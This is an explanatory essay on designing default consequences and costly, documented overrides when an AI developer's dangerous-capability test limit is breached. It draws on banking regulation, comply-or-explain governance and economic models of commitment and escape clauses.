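# Default Consequences with Documented Override When an AI Risk Limit Is Breached

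## Automatic, discretionary and presumptive responses to a breached limit

A risk limit is a level of some measured quantity that an organisation decides in advance to treat as too high. Banks limit how much they could lose if a single client fails, and AI developers have begun to set limits on how well a model performs at dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems. An organisation can commit in advance to a response that nobody may stop once a limit is breached, or it can wait for its leaders to decide what to do. A middle option is a fixed response that follows unless leaders override it, which they may do only under conditions the organisation wrote down beforehand. Versions of this middle option exist in banking, corporate governance, medicine, the courts and government, and some AI developers have adopted parts of it.

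### The terms, and an example

An *indicator* is a measured quantity that an organisation tracks because it signals a change in risk; risk managers often call it a key risk indicator. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the term from older industries to AI, where the most important indicator is usually a model's score on a test of a dangerous capability. The *limit*, which Campos and colleagues call a threshold, is the value of the indicator beyond which the organisation must respond. In finance, under the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), an institution's board decides how much risk the whole institution will take on, and limits divide that amount among business lines and types of risk.

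A limit on an AI test is derived in a similar way. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer decides to tolerate at most a 1% chance per year of causing economic damage on the scale of $500 million. Its experts work back from that figure and conclude that a model scoring 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, is safe to have only if the developer protects it against theft to a stated standard. The 60% matters only as a stand-in for a judgement about what people could do with such a model if they got hold of it.

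Suppose a developer has a limit of 60% on a hacking test and plans to release a new model in ten days. The testing team gets a result of 64%, which is a *breach*. The *default consequence*, if the developer has adopted one, is what follows from the breach unless someone with authority sets it aside. In this example, the release waits until the security team has put stronger protections in place.

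A breach means that a measurement has crossed the limit, but the underlying risk may not have changed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024), which cover the risk that the other side of a trade will fail to pay, distinguish "technical" breaches, caused by bad data or a wrong mapping in the bank's systems, from breaches that reflect a real exposure. They also identify "passive" breaches, in which the market has moved but the bank has made no new trade. Neither kind is exempt from review. In the example, the model's 64% score would resemble a technical breach if the answers had leaked into its training data, or a passive breach if somebody had given an unchanged model better tools.

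An *override* is a recorded decision to set aside the default consequence for one breach. The limit stays at 60%, and the next model to exceed it is subject to the same hold. An override differs from a violation, such as an executive releasing the model without telling anyone, and from a rule change, such as a board raising the limit to 70%, though all three can look similar from outside.

### The same breach under three designs

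Under an *automatic response*, the release stops and stays stopped until the protections are in place. Nobody in the company, including the chief executive, may restart it sooner. Testing staff have to take the reading and report it, but nobody decides what happens next. Campos and colleagues come close to this design. They say that if a developer cannot reach the level of control that the breach calls for, development "must be put on hold until sufficient controls are implemented", and they describe no procedure for lifting the hold early.

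That last point is true only if the company has built the stop into its machinery, for instance with a release system that will not run without the testing team's sign-off. If the stop exists only in a written policy, someone still has to enforce it against colleagues who are ten days from a launch, and an automatic response can become a discretionary one without anyone deciding that it should. A stop that does work will block the release whether the breach came from a leaked answer key or a real gain in capability.

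With a *discretionary response*, leaders choose what to do after the breach, and no default applies in the meantime. Much of the formal guidance on risk limits in finance works this way. The Financial Stability Board expects the chief risk officer to promptly tell the board and the chief executive about any material breach that could push the institution past its overall appetite for risk. The board should then "discuss and monitor to ensure appropriate action is taken", but the institution decides what counts as appropriate. In the example, the testing team tells the risk officer, who tells the chief executive and the directors, and any of them may propose a delay or a second test. But the release is already scheduled, so anyone who wants to stop it has to call a meeting and persuade the others. If the chief executive is travelling and the board next meets in three weeks, the model is released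 on the planned day without anyone having decided that it should be.

Detailed procedures for handling a breach can still leave the response to managers' discretion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, sets such procedures in its standards for larger banks. The OCC (2023) version applies to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, though the OCC (2025) has since proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion. These banks must identify breaches, grade them by severity, and have protocols for when to inform the board and the regulator. They must also describe in writing how they have resolved or will resolve each breach, and attach consequences to breaches according to their size and how often they recur. But the bank still chooses how to resolve a breach and how quickly. The consequences serve to hold people accountable,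 and the standards do not specify an action that takes effect while managers decide what to do.

Under *presumptive escalation*, a score of 64% stops the release by default, but leaders may still go ahead on the planned day if they meet the stated conditions. The testing team's job is the same as before, but whoever wants to release must now call the meeting and make the case. If the chief executive is travelling and the next board meeting is three weeks away, the release stays on hold.

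When nobody acts, presumptive escalation gives the same result as an automatic response and the opposite result from a discretionary one. But it resembles the discretionary design in leaving the final decision to leaders, who can still release the model. The presumption should therefore matter most when leaders are busy, divided or unsure, because doing nothing is then easy. It can restrain a chief executive who is determined to ship only as far as the conditions on the override allow, and if those are just a form and a signature, the hold might last only an afternoon.

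None of the three designs works if nobody runs the test. Campos and colleagues want developers to fix the frequency of testing in advance, based on both calendar time and growth in the computing power used in training, and want independent third parties to check the test protocols. Without requirements like these, the easiest way for a developer to avoid any limit is to delay testing until after the release.

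### Four conditions on an override

The usual conditions for an override are written reasons, approval by a second party, an expiry date and disclosure. Each adds to the *override burden*, which is the effort, delay, exposure and blame that an override brings to the person who makes it. The conditions differ in how they add to this burden and in how they fail.

Requiring written reasons slows the decision down. An executive who has to explain in writing why a score of 64% does not matter must find out what the test measures and what the missing protections were for, and must commit to a claim that somebody could later check against the facts, such as "The model's successes were all on tasks with published solutions." An executive could also meet the requirement by writing "Management is comfortable with the residual risk," but nobody could check that statement in the same way.

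Requiring approval from a *second party*, meaning a person or body other than the one seeking the override, means the reasons must persuade someone who can refuse. The second party might be a risk officer, a committee, the board, or someone outside the company. This check is weaker the more the second party stands to lose by refusing. A risk officer whose bonus depends on the launch provides no real check, and the OCC standards try to address this by having the board or its risk committee approve the risk chief's pay and removal.

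An override can be given an expiry date, so that after thirty days, for example, the hold returns unless someone makes the case again. This restores the presumption in favour of the default. It also guards against exceptions that made sense in the week of a launch but, as often happens, are still in force a year later because no one had a reason to revisit them. Expiry works for an AI model only if the developer can still withdraw it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do so when the thirty days are up, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies people have kept.

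Disclosure reveals an override to people who had no part in the decision, such as the full board, a regulator, shareholders or the public. The choice of audience matters because each can act on the information in different ways. Disclosure is meant to work partly by influencing the decision before it is made. An executive who knows that others will read the reasons may write better ones or decide to delay the launch, but may also be tempted to avoid having the matter classed as an override.

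### Two working models

The oldest large-scale model for publicly departing from a default comes from British stock exchange rules. In May 1991, when confidence in company accounts was low, the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) published a Code of Best Practice for company boards and recommended that every listed company state in its annual report whether it complied and give reasons wherever it did not, an approach known as *comply or explain*. The Stock Exchange undertook to make the statement a condition of listing. The Committee preferred this approach to a statute because it expected a legal minimum to encourage boards to obey the letter of the rules and neglect their spirit. The Combined Code replaced the Code of Best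 Practice in 1998, according to Lexis Web's *Codes of Practice*, but comply or explain survived, and Cambridge Judge Business School calls it the cornerstone of corporate governance practice in the UK.

The other model comes from banking. It is the *temporary excess approval*, which is permission to stay above a risk limit for a fixed period. Under the Basel Committee's guidelines, people independent of the trading business set the limit, and an independent risk function must approve any exception to it. Large exceptions also go to senior management. The bank keeps an audit trail of the approvals and must have a workable plan for reducing the exposure after a breach, including in markets where selling is hard. The guidelines' provisions on limits set no maximum period, so a bank that wants its approvals to expire must set the date itself.

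Comply or explain relies on written reasons and disclosure. A board that departs from the Code needs nobody's permission, but it publishes its reasons and shareholders judge them afterwards, perhaps many months later. An excess approval relies instead on a second party and, where the bank sets one, an expiry date. The risk function can refuse before the exposure continues, but shareholders and the public need never learn of the request. If the hacking test were handled through comply or explain, the developer could release the model on schedule and explain its decision in its next annual report. Under excess approval, the developer would have to hold the model back until the risk function agreed, and there might be no record of the decision outside the company.

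They also differ in what they take a departure to mean. The Financial Reporting Council, which now maintains the UK code, has grown worried that companies comply too mechanically. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) treats an explained departure as evidence of better governance than box-ticking, particularly where a provision does not suit the company, and urges shareholders to view departures favourably. A departure can last indefinitely if the company makes that clear. A bank above its limit, by contrast, is expected to fix the problem. A dangerous-capability limit is much closer to the bank's case, because the developer chose the number believing that it was unsafe to exceed it without better protections, and explaining a breach does not improve those protections.

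This is why the plentiful evidence from comply or explain needs careful handling. Companies began making the required statements almost at once. According to a monitoring document of 30 November 1994, listed in the Cadbury archive at Cambridge Judge Business School, all but one of 631 companies included a statement of compliance or non-compliance in their reports. That figure does not show how many boards had changed anything in order to report compliance. The FRC also reports finding several companies that, in later statements, claimed full compliance despite departures from the code that they had not disclosed.

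A presumptive design may change what leaders do or only what they write down. In the example, a fairly direct test is whether leaders respond to the 64% score by delaying some releases or bringing forward some protections when they otherwise would not have. If the model ships on the planned day with no earlier protections, the presumption has only added documentation.

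## Why an override should be possible but costly

A rule about breaches has to work even when leaders would rather not follow it. An automatic response may be wrong then, because the breach might be a false alarm, but a discretionary response may be too weak. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for central banks and government budgets, and several of their models favour a rule that leaders can break only by taking on a burden. For a breached risk limit, this is the override burden, called the *override cost* when treated as a single quantity.

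### The commitment problem

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why a government with good aims and a sound understanding of the economy might still do better by limiting its own discretion. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build, but where, once houses stand, the best course is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people believed the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they expect it to protect any houses there, so they build them and the government builds the levees. The government makes a sensible choice at each step but still ends up with a result it did not want.

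What people do today depends on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Once tomorrow comes, their choices are already fixed, so the government has no reason to take that influence into account. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at every date, given what has already happened and that later choices will be made the same way. The plan that would work best overall usually fails this test, so a government free to reconsider will abandon it, which is known as the *commitment problem*.

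Their main application is inflation. In the model, unemployment depends on the gap between expected and actual inflation:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is a positive constant. If people expect stable prices, the government is tempted to create a burst of inflation to lower unemployment. People know this and raise their expectations until any further inflation would hurt more than the extra jobs are worth. At that point actual and expected inflation are equal and unemployment is back at u*. A government compelled to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, find that welfare is much lower when a central bank cannot commit than when it targets inflation.

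Suppose a developer sets a 60% limit on a hacking test. Months before any breach, its security team decides whether to start building the protections that the limit requires. If the team expects leaders to waive the hold, it will work on something else. When the model then scores 64%, the protections are half a year away instead of two weeks. A hold that long would be very expensive, so waiving it may be the best choice left.

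This argument has little force unless people plan around the limit, acting before a breach on what they expect leaders to do after it. A separate reason for constraining leaders is that they may care less about the harm than the people who would suffer it. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model does not have this bias, but the leaders in most of the later models do.

### Rules with an escape clause

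A rule with no exceptions keeps policymakers from giving in to temptation, but it also keeps them from responding to unforeseen events. The political economist Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, gives the example of a steady two percent inflation target, which would be poor policy during a war or a bank run. Nobody can list all such events in advance, and a clause such as "except when circumstances justify it" would also let policymakers abandon the target to win votes before an election.

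In 1989 Robert Flood and Peter Isard examined a compromise for monetary policy in which the authorities follow a simple rule in ordinary times and use their judgement when a shock is large enough. This can beat both a rigid rule and full discretion, because it keeps expectations in check most of the time and still lets the authorities respond to emergencies. It rests on the assumption that something keeps the authorities to the rule in ordinary times, and that the public believes this.

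Without that belief, an escape clause can do harm. Suppose a country fixes its exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency. Investors who expect a devaluation demand higher interest rates, and workers demand higher wages, until holding the rate becomes so painful that the government devalues without an emergency. The country might have done better with a rate it could not change. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the security team that makes the hold longer because it expects a waiver also makes the waiver more likely.

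*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best possible plan and then breaks it with a fixed probability, which the public knows. In the model, a bank with fairly little credibility already gets most of the gains from commitment. That is encouraging for any rule that leaders will sometimes set aside. But the breaks in the model are random, while leaders at an AI developer are most likely to break a rule when it blocks something they want.

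In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps expected inflation low, but such a banker does too little to support output after an economic shock. The government therefore keeps the power to override or dismiss the banker at a fixed cost to itself (New Zealand's central bank law contains an override of this general kind). When a shock is small, the government would rather accept the banker's decision than bear that cost. When a shock is extreme, the government would bear it, and the banker, anticipating this, gives way just enough to avoid being overridden. The best cost is above zero, because a free override would bring back discretion, but still finite, so that the country isn't stuck with the banker's preferred decision in a catastrophe.

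In Lohmann's model, nobody uses the override, because the threat of it is enough to make the central banker adjust policy in advance. A developer that reports no overrides in three years may therefore have leaders who respect its limits, or it may have a risk team that shortens each hold from two months to two weeks whenever it senses that the chief executive is about to step in. Giving way is desirable in the model because the banker does so only for extreme shocks and both sides can see how large the shock is. That reasoning does not justify a risk team that gives way because it is afraid of the chief executive.

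The model assumes a cost without explaining where it comes from. The law alone cannot create it, because a government that can create a central bank by law can also change the law. In her later article, Lohmann argues that the cost comes from an audience that can notice a broken commitment and punish it. Voters can punish severely but cannot follow complicated excuses, while specialists can follow the excuses but have less power to punish. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year and regularly missed it, but it kept its reputation because it explained each miss to experts who understood the reasons. Ideally, then, an override would carry a high cost when the reasons are bad and a low one when they are good. A cost that is the same for everyone, such as having to fill in a long form, cannot do that directly, so it has to rely on leaders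 wanting the override more in some cases than in others.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of a 64% score, suppose pausing the release causes a loss of 5, with all losses in the same arbitrary units. Continuing causes a loss of 10 if the breach reflects a real danger, which has a probability of 0.3, and a loss of 1 if it is close to a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.7. Only leaders can tell which case they are in. They bear the full loss from a pause but only 40% of the losses from continuing, since most victims of a hacking tool are outside the company.

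An automatic pause causes a loss of 5 every time. Leaders with discretion compare that 5 with the loss they would feel from continuing, which is 4 in the harmful case and 0.4 in the benign one, so they continue in both. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, so with these numbers discretion is better than an automatic pause even though the leaders are biased. Pausing only in the harmful case would be ideal, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2.

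The pause could instead be a default that leaders can override, with each override causing a real loss, such as staff time or delay. If that loss is 1.5, continuing in the harmful case would feel to leaders like a loss of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. This is worse than the loss of 5 from pausing, so they pause. In the benign case, continuing would feel like 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9, so they override. The expected loss is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (1 + 1.5) = 3.25. If an override adds a loss of only 0.5, continuing in the harmful case would feel like 4.5, which is still less than 5. Leaders then override every time, and the expected loss is 3.7 + 0.5 = 4.2.

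| Design | Harmful case | Benign case | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | Pause | Pause | 5.00 |
| Discretion | Continue | Continue | 3.70 |
| Default pause, override cost 0.5 | Override | Override | 4.20 |
| Default pause, override cost 1.5 | Pause | Override | 3.25 |
| Default pause, override cost above 4.6 | Pause | Pause | 5.00 |

A default that is too easy to override is worse than no default at all, because it changes no decisions and the company still has to do the paperwork for each override. People may nonetheless describe such a procedure as "better than nothing".

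The override cost separates the two cases when it is high enough to stop leaders in the harmful case and low enough to let them through in the benign one. They pause in the harmful case if 4 plus the cost exceeds 5, so the cost must be above 1. They override in the benign case if 0.4 plus the cost is less than 5, so it must be below 4.6. In general, if C is the cost of pausing to the leaders, H and B are the losses from continuing in the harmful and benign cases, and s is the share of those losses that leaders feel, the override cost k must satisfy

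C − sH < k < C − sB

Lohmann describes much the same range in words, as a cost "just low enough" that an override is sometimes worthwhile and "just high enough" that it is not always worthwhile.

The width of the range is s(H − B), here 3.6, so it depends on how much leaders care about the difference between the two cases. If they felt only 10% of the losses, the range would run from 4 to 4.9, and a designer who slightly misjudged the override cost would get either constant overrides or none. If they felt none of the losses, no override cost would separate the cases. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe reach a similar conclusion about central banks. In their model, the best rule is a cap on inflation, which should be tighter the worse the commitment problem is. If the problem is severe enough, the bank should have no discretion. Leaders who felt half the losses or more, however, would pause in the harmful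 case without any override cost.

Pressure to release raises the whole range in which the override cost must fall. Suppose a pause still costs 5 overall but feels like 20 to the leaders, because a rival is about to launch and their bonuses depend on being first. The override cost must now be between 16 and 19.6, so 1.5 is too low.

Whether the arrangement is worth having depends on the probability of harm, which does not appear in the formula. With an override cost of 1.5, the default pause beats discretion only if at least about 23% of breaches are harmful. If the figure were 10%, the default would cost 2.75 and discretion 1.9, because the company would keep incurring the override cost on false alarms. A higher limit or a more accurate test would then be the better remedy. Even in the original example, leaders override 70% of breaches when the design is working as intended, so a high override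 rate alone does not prove that they are ignoring the rule.

Raising the cost of an override, k, also raises the expected loss, which is 2.2 + 0.7k inside the separating range. Above a cost of about 2.1 the default is worse than discretion, and above 4 it is worse than an automatic pause, even though leaders make the right choice every time. The loss rises because overriding in the benign case wastes resources. If the cost were something leaders dislike but that uses up no resources, such as defending the decision to the directors, the loss would stay close to 2.2 across the range. Lohmann makes a similar observation about the 1957 and 1992 reforms of the German central bank, which hurt politicians a good deal without harming the German economy. A designer should therefore prefer personal exposure to paperwork, but keep any paperwork that helps people find out which case they are in.

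The example also assumes that leaders know whether a case is harmful or benign. If they had no idea, they would compare 5 with 40% of the average loss, which is about 1.5, and would override in both cases whenever the cost was below roughly 3.5. An override cost can make leaders act on what they know, but it doesn't help them tell harmful cases from benign ones.

### Checking the reasons instead of charging for them

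The example relies on a price to separate real dangers from false alarms because nobody outside the leadership can tell them apart. If somebody could find out, even at some expense, the leaders' reluctance would matter less. Halac and Yared (2020) analyse a general version of this possibility in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. A principal, such as a company's headquarters, sets limits for an agent, such as a division manager. The agent knows more than the principal about how much spending is justified but always wants to spend somewhat more than the principal would choose. The principal can pay for an audit that reveals what the agent knows.

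If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a "threshold with an escape clause". The agent may spend freely up to a threshold. To spend more, the agent may request an audit and receives the amount the audit shows to be right. This rule works because auditing large requests stops an agent who needs little from posing as one who needs a lot, which lets the principal keep the threshold tight, as Halac and Yared (2016) explain in an earlier version of *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*. Auditing everyone is never worthwhile, however low the fee.

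If audits are more expensive, the best rule can change. The principal may do better to audit only middling requests and approve the largest without an audit. But managers with middling needs would be tempted to claim the largest amounts to avoid the audit, so the principal has to deter them by making the unaudited amounts wastefully large and sticking to them. A principal who would step in to correct the waste cannot run this scheme, and for that principal the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile. Few boards would knowingly stick to a wasteful outcome for the sake of incentives, so the threshold rule is probably the relevant one for a developer.

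In this model, the agent's share of the audit fee can be zero. The prospect of being found out restrains the agent, so an override could be free for an honest applicant. In the worked example, suppose a review adds 0.5 to the loss, always identifies the true case, and allows an override only in the benign one. Leaders in the harmful case then have no reason to apply, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.55. Using the same 0.5 for a form that nobody checks gave a loss of 4.2. If the reviewer approves everything, the loss returns to 4.2.

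The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the audit is accurate and that the principal acts on it. For a hacking test, accuracy varies with the question. A reviewer can find out whether leaked answers produced the 64% by giving the model fresh tasks. It is much harder to establish whether criminals would do serious damage with the model, and the reviewer may know little more about that than the leaders do. An override cost is most useful for the second kind of question, where checking cannot give an answer and the leaders' willingness to accept that cost is some evidence of what they believe.

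Germany's fiscal rule, which Halac and Yared use as an illustration, combines the two approaches. Until 2010 the government could exceed its limit because of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which is difficult to verify. Since then it has been able to do so only for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside its control. Parliament must approve the exception and a plan to repay the excess. The narrower grounds are easier to check, and the repayment plan makes the exception costly even when it is justified.

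### Whether the cost reaches the decider

All these results assume that the person who decides to override also bears the full cost. In a company, the chief executive may make the decision while a policy team spends three weeks writing the justification. Suppose the override costs the company 1.5 in total but the leaders bear only 0.5 of it. They override every time, as they did when the total cost was 0.5, and the expected loss is 3.7 + 1.5 = 5.2, which is worse than every design in the table, including the automatic pause. Longer forms make this worse because they add work for the staff but barely affect the person who signs. A requirement that the chief executive present the case in person, and answer for it later if it proves wrong, is harder to delegate.

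Repetition can also lower the cost of an override. Leaders can reuse parts of the first justification in the second, reviewers get used to approving, and an earlier override becomes a reason for the next. If a cost of 1.5 fell by a fifth with each use, it would be 1.2 the second time and 0.96 the third, which is too low to stop leaders in the harmful case. At some banks, approvals of excess risk have met less resistance as they were renewed. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) gives a larger example. Chile's government broke its own fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration continued to ignore it despite public criticism.

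The wider record of fiscal rules is mixed. By 2015, 92 countries had them, up from seven in 1990, but governments comply only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Halac and Yared. Breaches are more common where institutions are weak, where limits are strict, and after bad shocks. The rules still appear to restrain borrowing somewhat. In the European Union, governments that break them pay interest rates 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points higher, relative to a safe benchmark, than governments that comply. Some of that difference may reflect rule-breakers' weaker finances, so it probably overstates the effect of the breach itself.

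Raising the cost with each override could address the problem of repetition. The first override in a year might need the chief executive's signature and the risk officer's agreement. The second might go to the full board, and the third might also need an outside reviewer and a public statement. In the worked example, a personal cost that started at 1.5 and rose by 1 each time would still separate the cases at the fourth override, at 4.5. At the fifth, it would be 5.5, and the pause would become automatic in practice. Leaders who foresee this have a reason to save their early overrides for cases that matter, which raises the real cost of even the first one.

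Gradual penalties face a theoretical objection. In the 2022 model, penalties hurt society as well as the government and cannot exceed some maximum. Halac and Yared show that the best rule then imposes either no penalty or the maximum, because intermediate penalties do damage without deterring enough. Harsher maximum penalties allow a tighter limit and lead to fewer breaches. But the model covers a single borrowing decision, so it leaves out how habit lowers resistance to overrides. Penalties that rise with each override address that problem. The model still counts against small penalties for small breaches, and against a first step so mild that leaders never notice it.

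Escalation also has a practical weakness. A faulty test could produce a false alarm with every new model, and leaders would use up their easy overrides on them. Not counting technical breaches would help, provided someone other than the leaders decides which breaches are technical.

An override cost is least likely to deter a release worth billions. Paperwork and an awkward board meeting are trivial beside that sum, and raising the cost step by step from 1.5 will not bring it to 16 in time to matter. The gap is smaller for an employed executive, who receives only a small part of the billions and could lose a job or a reputation. A founder with a large shareholding has far more to gain and may also control the board that would impose the cost. The cost may never be high enough to deter such a founder, in which case the release will stop only if someone else has the power to refuse it.

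## The default consequence and what starts it

A hold on a release takes effect only when somebody declares a breach and somebody stops the release. In the example of the 64% score, the testing team might have the power to declare a breach on the day it gets the result. Or it might have to pass the result to a vice-president, who spends two weeks checking the data while the model is released on schedule. Who carries out the hold matters just as much. Release engineers who report to the executive behind the launch would have to defy their boss to enforce it, whereas if the security team controls the release system, the executive has to persuade that team to lift the hold.

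A developer also has to decide when the hold begins and whether it applies while leaders consider an override. In the earlier example, the hold applied from the moment of the breach, so any delay counted against the executive. If the hold begins only after the board rejects an override, a slow board or an incomplete file works in the executive's favour.

U.S. regulations specify many of these details for failing banks and for nuclear reactors with broken safety equipment. The bank rule is better documented, partly because it applied to hundreds of banks during the financial crisis that began in 2007.

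### Five levels of capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it paid everyone it owes. Losses reduce capital first. Once capital is gone, further losses fall on the bank's creditors and on the fund the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses to repay insured depositors. Owners of a bank with almost no capital have a reason to gamble, because they keep any winnings and the fund bears much of the loss.

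During the 1980s regulators often gave such banks time to recover, a practice known as forbearance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 cases and concluded in 1991 that regulators should have been tougher in 37. It proposed "tripwires" that would require regulators to act. The regulators objected that they had to judge each bank individually and that nobody could quantify factors such as the quality of management. GAO answered that tripwires would reduce their discretion without eliminating it. In December 1991 Congress enacted a tripwire based on capital, called *prompt corrective action*.

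The statute, section 1831o of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, sorts banks into five categories and leaves regulators to set most of the boundaries. *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives the OCC's boundaries for the banks it supervises. The table shows two of the ratios used to set them. The total capital ratio compares capital with assets weighted by their risk, while the leverage ratio compares a narrower measure of capital with unweighted assets. Falling short on any one ratio puts a bank in the undercapitalised category or the one below it.

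| Category | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stronger action by the regulator, and no bonuses without its approval |
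| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Same separate test | Closure within 90 days unless the regulator makes an exception |

Most of these breaches don't need an official to declare them. Under the OCC's rule, a bank's category takes effect on the most recent of three dates: when its quarterly financial report was due, when examiners delivered a final report, or when the OCC notified it in writing. A bank gains nothing by filing late because the rule uses the due date. If an event between reports would put the bank in a lower category, the bank has 15 days to tell the OCC, which then decides whether to change the bank's category.

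Some of the consequences need no order either. A bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised. Once it is undercapitalised, it generally may not expand its assets, buy another company or open a branch until its regulator has accepted a plan for restoring its capital. The bank normally has 45 days to submit the plan, and the regulator then has 60 days, again normally, to rule on it. The limits apply in the meantime, so a bank that wants to grow has a strong reason to submit an acceptable plan. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, and is liable for up to 5% of the bank's assets.

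For a significantly undercapitalised bank, the regulator must choose at least one measure from a list that includes dismissing directors and shutting down risky activities. The statute makes three measures the default: forcing the bank to raise capital or merge, restricting its dealings with affiliated companies, and capping the interest it pays on deposits. The regulator can set any of them aside by determining in writing that the measure "would not further the purpose of this section". It needs nobody else's agreement, and the determination does not expire. The presumption is therefore fairly weak, although the bank's senior executives cannot receive a bonus or pay rise without the regulator's written approval.

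### Ninety days to closure

The conditions are much stricter once a bank is critically undercapitalised, which happens when its tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets. Tangible equity excludes assets such as goodwill that would be hard to sell in a crisis. A critically undercapitalised bank needs the FDIC's written permission for any major transaction outside its usual business.

Within 90 days the regulator must appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank to sell it or wind it up. With the FDIC's agreement, it may instead appoint a conservator to take control. Any other course requires the regulator to determine, again with the FDIC's agreement, that it would "better achieve the purpose of this section", and to document why. The statute defines that purpose as resolving banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. A regulator who wanted to keep a bank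 open because of its importance to the local economy would therefore have to show that doing so was also likely to save the fund money. (This exception is separate from the systemic risk exception that regulators used in 2023 to protect uninsured depositors.)

An exception to closure lasts at most 90 days. If a bank becomes critically undercapitalised on 1 March, its regulator has until 30 May to close it or document an alternative. An exception made on 30 May expires in late August, and the regulator must then appoint a receiver or conservator unless it makes a new determination, with new reasons and the FDIC's agreement. No one has to make the case for closure at that point, because it follows unless the regulator and the FDIC agree on an alternative.

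Renewals also have a limit. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so. Because the test covers that whole quarter, the deadline falls about a year after the breach or somewhat later, though summaries of the law often give it as 270 days. The regulator can still avoid appointing a receiver if it and the FDIC find that the bank has positive net worth, has substantially complied with its capital plan, is profitable or moving towards profit, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of both agencies must also certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

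This is close to the arrangement described earlier, in which overrides become more demanding. The first exception needs a documented argument, and the last needs two named people to vouch for the bank. If they are wrong, an inquiry will probably follow, because the statute requires an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, to review any failure that causes a material loss to the fund. The threshold for a material loss is currently $50 million in general.

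The FDIC makes a good second party because its fund pays if the bank gets worse. But it is also the main federal regulator of many state-chartered banks. When it seeks an exception for one of those banks, it needs only its own agreement, so the requirement adds little.

### How the deadline held up

Regulators kept to the deadline during the financial crisis. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, counted 117 banks that became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Regulators closed 105 of them within 90 days. They closed the other 12 between the 91st and 129th days, which the inspectors general found was within allowable extensions.

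The rule is a sharp change from the forbearance of the 1980s. Regulators told the inspectors general that they valued a "bright line" that state officials and bankers could easily understand. *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (GAO, 2011) reports that regulators also said the rule strengthened state regulators who were under heavy pressure to leave a bank open. The 90 days gave the FDIC time to look for buyers and let them inspect the bank's loans, which its officials said led to higher bids.

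The record contains much less evidence about renewals and the backstop. An exception made on the 90th day could have run until about the 180th, and every bank was closed well before then, so nobody learned whether a regulator would still find it hard to justify a third exception in writing, or whether the FDIC would still be willing to refuse.

Prompt closure did not prevent large losses. According to GAO, 569 banks were undercapitalised or worse at some point between January 2006 and September 2010, and 270 of them failed, each causing a loss to the fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was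 not statistically significant. Because one group had only 25 banks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The inspectors general compared the crisis with the period from 1980 to 1994 and found that losses had risen from about 21% of failed institutions' assets to about 25%. FDIC officials cautioned that the recent figures were early estimates. The two crises also differed in speed and in the kinds of loans that went bad, so the comparison cannot show that the rule made losses worse. Even so, closing banks on time was not enough to make failures cheap, as many economists had expected it would be.

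### A late signal

Exceptions explain very little of this. Only 12 of the 117 banks stayed open beyond the deadline, none by more than 39 days. The larger problem was that the countdown to the deadline started too late.

Capital is a lagging indicator because it falls only when a bank records its losses, so a bank can make reckless loans for years while its profits and capital look healthy. Among 120 failed banks that the inspectors general reviewed, examiners gave a seriously poor overall rating a median of 275 days before failure, but the banks became undercapitalised a median of only 107 days before it. Of 108 failed banks with data on their path through the capital categories, 20 dropped from one of the top two straight to critically undercapitalised.

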